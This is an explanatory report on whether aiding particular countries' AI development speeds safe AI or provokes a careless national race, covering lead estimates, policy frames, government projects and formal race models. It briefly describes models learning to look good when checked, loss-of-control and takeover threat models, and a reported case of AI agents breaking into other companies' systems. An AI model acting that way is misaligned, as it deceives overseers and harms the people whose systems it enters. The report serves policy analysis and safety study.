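# Whether helping particular countries can speed safe AI development without provoking a reckless national project

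## What does it mean to help a country develop AI safely?

Governments, companies and private donors help countries develop artificial intelligence (AI) by supplying money, computer chips or skilled people, opening their finished models to foreign users, sharing what they know about safety, or inviting a country into a joint project. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI would use such help to put careful developers ahead or to speed up safety research. Others fear that it would set off a low-caution national project, either by alarming rivals or by equipping the recipient. Such a project is a state-led or state-directed push for the most capable AI that puts speed ahead of testing, security and readiness to stop. Nobody has tested directly which effect is larger. The available evidence comes from formal models, the history of other technologies, and the conduct of governments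 and companies in 2025 and 2026.

### Frontier AI and what goes into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model can drop out of the frontier within months as better ones are released. At the end of 2026, these systems write software, carry out research tasks and do office work over many steps with little supervision. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, gives equal weight in its index to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In one of its coding tests, a model earns credit only if the maintainer of a software project would accept its change.

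Developers build such a model in two stages. Pretraining gives it its basic capabilities and takes a great deal of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). Post-training then refines how it performs particular tasks. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. But a new flagship model still needs a large pretraining run, and limits on remote access to compute affect those runs most, as the Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

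Developers also need talent, data, energy and money, and a country can be rich in one of these and still fall behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues that this cannot make up for the chips and memory it lacks. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The two countries differ less in data, because their developers pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion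 into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out what the Chinese state spends.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend rather than goals of its own. It remains unsolved partly because developers cannot simply infer a system's goals from its behaviour. They train a model by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A model can earn high scores because it has learned to do what its developers want or because it has learned only to look good when checked. Researchers have no agreed test for reliably distinguishing the two. The problem grows as models become more capable, because people find it harder to check work they could not have done themselves.

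### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies lead, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The lead looks smaller when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure.

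These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in October, the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, so some of the recent widening may be due to the change in measurement. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, tested a different Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind. Three to eight months is a fair estimate of the lag based on all these results, and it is consistent with the average of seven months since 2023 found by the research group Epoch AI.

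By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, so the rest of the world has had to buy, rent or adapt what others build. Writers on AI policy use the term "middle powers" for advanced economies in this position, such as France, Japan and South Korea. Some middle powers want sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a state can use without another state's permission. Most offers of help go to countries like these, and few would bring a recipient anywhere near the frontier.

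### The caution frame and the competition frame

The idea of helping some countries and not others owes much to Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2021. That year, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on the personal blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress.

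People who use the caution frame focus on how carefully developers build advanced AI. Their greatest fear is a rushed project that produces AI that pursues its own goals, and their second is a world in which armed coalitions with very advanced technology try to get ahead of one another. They would build trust between the great powers, discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI, and use the time gained for alignment research. People who use the competition frame care more about who builds it first. They would steer investment towards less authoritarian countries and speed up the companies whose leaders seem most likely to decide wisely.

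Helping a country go faster seems to belong to the competition frame, and many in the caution frame would count it as harm. But Karnofsky allowed that someone who cares mainly about caution might still want haste now, so that one country gets a clear enough lead to take its time later. Much of the case for selective help depends on that possibility.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. Beating an opponent stirs people more than avoiding a disaster that would hit everyone. People are also too sure which countries are the good ones, and speeding up a favoured country is exciting and lucrative work. On this view, putting a given country ahead could make things better or worse, while improving its government's values and judgement would help in either case.

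The choice between the frames depends largely on how hard alignment will be. Karnofsky cited an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from less than 5 per cent to more than 95 per cent, with answers spread across the whole range. The survey is old and its sample small, but it suggests that a government has little expert consensus to rely on.

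A year later, Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) applied the frames to funding decisions. Funders could put a great deal of money and talent into speeding AI development in particular places if there were good arguments that alignment will be manageable, but should push for coordination between developers and between states if there were good arguments that it will be very hard. Karnofsky thought that a funder could usefully spend billions of dollars on making one country or company more likely to come first, but only after establishing that this was a reasonably robust bet. At that point, Open Philanthropy's staff had only a rough spreadsheet model of outcomes by country.

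Karnofsky also saw a trade-off between putting AI in better hands and slowing the race to build it. Most actions that do the first also speed up AI development and intensify the race. Calls for caution are risky too, because those who are already careful are more likely to heed them and may then lose to those who aren't.

By 2023 Karnofsky was advising governments to avoid premature action, such as more research on making AI capable. Governments find it harder than companies to drop a project or rule that has stopped making sense, and Karnofsky thought they were already too inclined to see AI as a contest. Karnofsky advised them to hire people who understand the risks, pay for alignment research, strengthen information security, and find out how far other countries have really progressed, so that nobody races because of a false alarm. These are arguments, not evidence, and they date from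 when models were far weaker, but the central uncertainty remains.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert statements in a way that shows what else is at stake:

- Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Once AI does the work of AI research, even a small lead keeps growing. Holders of this view assume that the builders will stay in control of what they build.
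- Under the extinction doctrine, they will not. Methods for controlling superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, are not on track to be ready in time.
- Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but gives no one a decisive military advantage and does not end human civilisation.

Someone who holds the dominance doctrine has strong reason to help a trusted country build AI first. Under the extinction doctrine, speeding up any country brings the danger closer. Under the replacement doctrine, who gets to use AI matters more than who builds it first. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the three doctrines, and a government that plans for more than one will want different kinds of help at once.

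### Three meanings of "speeding safe AI"

People who favour speeding safe AI may have any of three aims in mind.

Helping can mean moving a careful developer ahead of careless ones. A helper can give that developer compute, money or staff, or can hold back its rivals with an export control, a legal limit on selling or providing a technology to foreign users. Under an American rule in force since 19 November 2026, certain overseas data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Such a delay would lengthen the American lead, but it would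 make AI safer only if the American developers are more careful and use some of the extra time for safety.

Another aim is to speed up testing and alignment research relative to capabilities, whoever owns the models. In July 2026, two AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This kind of work requires trained testers, access to models and shared methods. It uses far less compute than training a frontier model and does not give anyone a more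 capable model.

The remaining aim is to spread the benefits of existing AI systems to a country's clinics, schools and firms. This rarely requires the largest computers. The founder of a Chinese education company said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few companies making AI applications train their own specialised models, and that those that do can manage without very high-end computing. In July 2026 NDTV carried similar advice for India, which was to build domestic computing and trusted ways of evaluating AI, and not to try to replicate frontier models. A helper with this aim would offer affordable access, modest computing and people who can adapt a model to local needs.

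A helper who confuses these aims can easily give the wrong kind of help. A health ministry that wants AI for its clinics gains little from a cluster big enough to train a frontier model, and a later government could use that cluster for something else.

### Kinds of help and how they can backfire

| Kind of help | Who gives | Who receives |
|---|---|---|
| Money and talent | Governments, investors, donors | Developers and safety researchers in a chosen country |
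| Export controls on a rival | The leading country and its chip-making allies | The leading country's own developers, indirectly |
| Chips and data centres | Chip and cloud companies, under government licence | Partner governments and their companies |
| Access to models | Frontier developers | Partner governments, businesses and the public |
| Safety knowledge | AI safety institutes, companies, universities | Other governments and developers, rivals included |
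| A share in a joint project | Several governments together | The member countries |
| Technology in exchange for restraint | States that hold the technology | States that accept limits on their own programmes |

Any of these can backfire in two ways: the recipient races, or a rival does.

The recipient races if it uses the help but drops the caution the helper was counting on. Money, chips and engineers are as useful to a careless project as to a careful one. Even access to a finished model can pass on capability through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's design.

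A country that already leads can fall into the same habit. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down comfortably, and none had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down, and help that lengthens the lead does not make the country more cautious. Qian's evidence comes from conversations on one trip, so it shows that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

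A country's rival races when its leaders see help given to that country as a threat to themselves. This can happen without hostile intent on either side. In what researchers call race dynamics, each developer spends less on safety for fear that a competitor will finish first. Chinese companies are already responding to the American chip rules. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly need to rely on domestic chips, and Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. So far these companies are replacing a supplier they may lose, which is far from a reckless state programme. But with its own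 supply of good chips, China could mount such a programme more easily, and outsiders would have less power to slow it.

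## What would a low-caution national project be, and what could set one off?

No law, treaty or research field defines a low-caution national project. The phrase is only a description, and an observer would have to recognise such a project by signs like these:

- Government officials, rather than developers, decide which models to train and when.
- The people in charge hide the work from outside scientists, most legislators and other countries.
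- They set deadlines by what they believe a rival has achieved.
- Outsiders do little testing of the models, or cannot delay anything when they find a problem.
- Nobody has both the authority to stop the work and enough information to know when to use it.

State control and secrecy on their own are weak evidence that a project is low-caution. Governments run both careful and careless programmes, and any developer that wants to protect its models from theft has to keep some secrets.

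### Why state control does not make a project careless

A government can do some things for safety that a company can't. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The paper takes no position on whether the American government should take direct control of its development. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on how to make such a project safer and proposed seven features.

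Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Work would halt at thresholds agreed beforehand, and both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse new training runs. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also have a division to follow rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, and a programme to develop ways to verify international agreements. It would limit how far it relied on AI systems to carry out its research.

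American agencies have experience with urgent reporting. A system begun in 1959 cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. Stopping the project would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely, but leaders who won their budget by promising to beat a rival would struggle to keep that commitment.

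Nobody has tried these features in a national AI project, and several depend on staff speaking up, which secrecy makes harder. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a government that races towards superintelligence to work fast, in secret and without public input. Whoever controlled the resulting system would have a decisive advantage over foreign states and everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much more feasible. A board empowered by Congress protects people only while those who control the system still obey Congress.

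In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team compared a US national project with private development under light regulation. The team rated the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. It thought a national project would carry less risk of misuse, because fewer people would get hold of the models, but more risk of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime. These ratings are the team's own judgement. It considers both options unacceptably dangerous and favours an international halt to frontier development.

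### How likely is a project led by the US government?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop on this question. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26. The eleven participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts' previous employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and two major AI companies.

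The organisers asked participants to imagine that, by the end of 2035, an American developer builds the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants were to estimate the probability that the government leads the project. To qualify, the government would have to decide when to start and stop training and also acquire the finished model. Buying a model that a company had already built would not count.

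Participants first answered alone. They then saw one another's answers and reasons, studied historical data, discussed their disagreements and answered again. The organisers averaged the final answers without requiring a consensus. The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects, 63 per cent of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57 per cent of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40 per cent of the general-purpose technologies and 23 per cent of the past AI developments. A simple statistical model that gave each group equal weight produced an estimate of 59 per cent for the new system.

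The participants were more doubtful, giving an average estimate of 34 per cent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. They also split the total between five forms a government project could take.

| Form of project | Estimate | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government would not want to pick a winner | Rival companies may work badly together |
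| Contract with one private company | 9% | Companies already want to build such a system | Congress would have to fund it |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could hire staff from companies | Its laboratories lag far behind in talent and compute |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
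| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | An adversary's advance could call for a quick response | Companies are already trying to build the system |

If the government did lead, participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge.

Participants were very unsure of their estimates, with 90 per cent intervals that ran, on average, from 11 to 61 per cent. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the historical data, but the discussion changed few minds, and participants' first answers closely predicted their final ones. With so few participants, replacing one or two could have moved the average by several percentage points.

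The participants also weren't asked about caution. A careful government-led project would count towards the 34 per cent, while a careless one that the government pushed private companies into, without acquiring the model, would not. The forecast is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of a low-caution project. The participants' reasons are more useful. They thought a threat from China would make a government project more likely, and that tight budgets and a preference for private enterprise would make it less likely.

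### What exists in 2026

The nearest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to use AI in science and engineering. Its director, Darío Gil, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* that people overlook this. The challenges published in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* include childhood cancer, fusion power and the electricity grid, and several concern the design and production of nuclear weapons.

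Converge Digest noted that the Genesis Mission's founding order named no budget. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Even if they were all cash, they would equal less than 2 per cent of private investment in American AI. The money is also thinly spread, since the mission's first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

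The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office to set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Both chambers rejected the request. In November, a Senate committee recommended capping spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models.

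Gil describes the mission as a contest. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes him asking how fast China is setting the pace and saying that time is the one luxury the United States lacks. But Genesis funds teams through open calls, publishes its aims and is not meant to build the most capable general-purpose model. Its supercomputers could one day serve a project with that goal, so its budget and mandate are worth watching.

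The security agencies, too, mostly act as customers. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering them to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also requires systems in the field to be controllable and lines of accountability to be clear. The order to adapt existing technology suggests that the government isn't trying to own the frontier.

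The Super Intelligence Force's name makes it sound more like a racing project than it is. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. It therefore does not mean superintelligence in the usual sense. On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead the Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff.

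*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) found that the Force had no budget or statutory authority. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. Its first task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days (Engadget, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Justice Department has created a companion task force, which prosecutes misuse of AI and does not build AI systems (ExecutiveGov, *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*).

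Trump said the Force should keep America in the lead, and he has called warnings about AI a hoax. If a president wanted a national project, the intelligence and defence officials would already be meeting. The project would still need money from Congress and control over private companies, neither of which was in place in late 2026.

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI and aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027. China also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025. Local governments and state-backed funds invest too, so the total is hard to estimate.

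These programmes show that the state sets economic priorities, but they do not amount to a secret push for superintelligence. Moonshot and other leading Chinese developers are private companies. They release the weights of many of their best models, which a state trying to hide its progress would be unlikely to allow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A secret project could exist alongside the public ones, but it would need very large data centres, which are hard to conceal.

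### What could set one off

The trigger that worries most analysts is a belief that a rival is close to AGI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Three of the workshop's participants named national security, and China's progress above all, as a reason to expect a government project. Five thought an adversary's breakthrough would make the government more likely to compel a company to build the system.

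The belief need not be true. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and refugee scientists in the United States reasonably feared that Hitler's government would turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. But in 1942, the year the US Army took charge of the American project, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and handed the research to civilians. American investigators did not learn how little Germany had achieved until late 1944, when they found papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

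The Manhattan Project was secret, military and driven by fear of a rival, but some of its leaders still recognised a limit to the risks they would take. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first test destroying the atmosphere. Even so, fear of Germany helped to launch a project that continued after the German threat had ended.

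A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of models are imprecise and often wrong. An official who wanted a crash programme could cite the lowest estimate of China's lag, and an opponent could cite the highest. The workshop's organisers warned that overconfident public predictions of an imminent American project could also lead other countries to start their own.

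Governments outside the United States and China fear instead that they will lose access to the foreign models their economies depend on. The loss of access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that this could happen. Even a country with its own frontier companies can have its access disrupted. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 was followed by a governmentwide ban, and the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts for Anthropic's technology. A middle power that feared being cut off would probably buy computing power and adapt open-weight models, since it could not afford to train at the frontier. Such a programme might skimp on testing, but it would rarely be large enough to alarm the United States or China unless several countries pooled their resources or a leading power supplied the chips.

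Sudden new capacity changes what a government can do more than what it wants to do. Four workshop participants argued that American government laboratories were too far behind the companies in compute and talent to reach the milestone first. A large gift of chips, a wave of returning engineers or a stolen model could remove that obstacle for a government that already wanted to race. Theft could be the fastest route, since a state could copy in days a model that took its rival years to build. A government that acts cautiously while it has few chips may do so only because it has no choice, so a helper could misjudge its intentions.

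A public shock, such as a disaster or an adversary's dramatic demonstration, could also set off a national project. Workshop participants thought a national security shock could make the government willing to spend far more, enough to outspend private industry. One suggested that a disaster might lead to nationalisation, while another replied that officials would probably know enough about the companies' progress not to be surprised.

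The United States had a smaller shock in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The response was mild. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that technology executives agreed at the White House to voluntary standards and to work with independent auditors. The one-page agreement has no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign it. Several company leaders called for slower development, and the government did not take over the companies or impose limits on them. The danger came from American companies' own systems, and an attack that officials could blame on China might lead to a very different reaction.

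### Would a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that leaders would be wrong to race even if they had good information and were not under pressure from a shock. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that together they make racing extremely dangerous.

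If a superintelligent system could defeat any army, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. To be decisive, that advantage would have to cancel out nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing state might avoid an attack and find a problem with each. If the rival didn't realise what superintelligence could do, the state would have no one to race against. If the state tried to keep the project secret, its data centres and energy use would reveal it. If the rival held back because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rival that could steal the work could keep up, and one that couldn't would have more reason to attack.

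The same assumptions increase the risk of losing control. A gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up, so a decisive advantage implies very fast progress. Developers would then have little time to find new methods of control, and pressure from the race would draw staff and compute away from that work. Losing control would also do more harm if the system could overpower every army. Even if developers kept control, the power they gained could end the democracy they had meant to defend.

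Because of this, Katzke and Futerman see the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead think of the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

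Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so with these payoffs a government needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it is worth 9 instead of 2, a government needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. A leader who thinks alignment will be easy would put it much higher. The survey Karnofsky cited showed that experts disagree widely about that risk, so we cannot resolve the question with these numbers.

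Katzke and Futerman also count the concentration of power as a harm to the state. It would harm most citizens, but the few people who expected to hold that power might see it as a reason to go ahead. The argument is therefore strongest for governments whose leaders answer to the public.

The assumption that governments are well informed is weaker still. In a trust dilemma, a government that wrongly believes its rival has started racing will race too, much as the United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear of a German one. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons why racing would be unwise if their assumptions hold, but an unwise race can still happen. Helping one country could set one off if, for example, a large shipment of chips convinced a rival that restraint was over. Formal models provide a more careful analysis of how rivals respond.

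The assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, states lose their strongest reasons to attack a rival or to race. They might still compete for a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman treat separately. Most of what the American and Chinese governments were openly doing in 2026 was competition of this kind.

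Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways to check that each side complies. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. They think superintelligence would be an easier case, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and because no part of the economy relies on superintelligence before it is built. Satellites can see large data centres, but American and Chinese companies already have them for ordinary business, and a satellite cannot tell what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors would need to know whether a company was serving customers or training a more capable model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan would become harder to enforce if developers could spread training across many sites or found methods needing much less compute.

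## When does helping one country make a race safer or more dangerous?

Researchers use formal models to study a technology race as a game in which each player decides how careful to be while guessing what its rivals will do. The researchers specify each player's goals and options, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own. They then change one number, such as the size of the lead, to see whether the chance of disaster goes up or down. They can model foreign help as such a change. The models support conflicting conclusions about whom to help, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what players know, whether players can wait and who can cause a disaster.

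### How a lead buys safety

Much of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities describe the race:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without a disaster if that team wins.
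- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The leader's margin, *D*, is the capability of the best team minus the capability of the second best.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

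Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, for an average of *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

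The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which it still wins, which is *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. Since the leader always wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but support it with a short verbal argument instead of algebra.

| Situation | Margin *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
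|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A helper strengthens the leader | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| A helper strengthens the runner-up | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The rivals become less hostile | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to build AI faster.

Helping a country in third place does not change the risk until that country overtakes the runner-up. If it starts 0.7 behind the leader and the runner-up is 0.4 behind, help worth 0.2 leaves the risk at 60 per cent. Help worth 0.5 makes it the new runner-up, 0.2 behind the leader, and raises the risk to 80 per cent. Most middle powers are so far behind that ordinary aid would have no effect in this model.

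A helper could also try to push the runner-up into first place. With *e* at 1, help worth 1.0 would turn a deficit of 0.4 into a lead of 0.6, and the risk would end up at 40 per cent. But the two teams would draw level along the way, and the formula gives a 100 per cent chance of disaster when they are tied. The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't show how dangerous a brief tie would be. A real aid programme would take years and might stall when the teams are level.

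Risk also depends on the number of serious competitors. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. With more teams, one is more likely to be close behind the leader. Help that creates a new contender is therefore riskier than the example of the distant third country suggests, and merging two teams usually makes the race safer.

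These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the higher score wins for certain, every team is equally hostile to every other, and the losers' systems are harmless. The case for helping the leader also assumes that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader converts its whole advantage into precautions. Only evidence about real leaders' behaviour can show whether they do this.

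### Which developer should a helper subsidise?

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager come closest to addressing the question a helper faces. They suppose that someone who wants a safer race can lower the price of compute, for everyone or for one developer, and ask how developers would use the cheaper compute.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the compute it spends on performance, *B* is its productivity and β sets how quickly returns diminish. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 has a 75% chance of beating a single rival with a performance of 1. The weaker side always has some chance of winning, unlike under the rule Armstrong and colleagues use.

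The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is its safety compute and *p* is its system's performance. A high *A* means safety takes little compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If someone does, every developer loses *d*.

Cheaper compute for everyone can make the race safer or more dangerous. If two identical developers double both kinds of spending, their odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. So general aid with computing is safe only if safety work keeps pace with the growing power of the systems. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance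 does, so a helper can't look up θ.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race as safe as the helper wants, because rivals can barely compete and the recipient can use the subsidized compute for precautions. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous, because the recipient first uses it to compete harder. The benefit of a large subsidy depends on the recipient wanting performance only to win. A government that also wants powerful AI for its army or economy would keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out, so a large subsidy would no longer guarantee safety.

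Jensen and colleagues then compare developers who differ in productivity. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, subsidising the more productive developer does more good because, as in the earlier model, the wider gap puts the leader under somewhat less pressure. But in their example, where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the safest policy at high values of θ is to subsidise neither.

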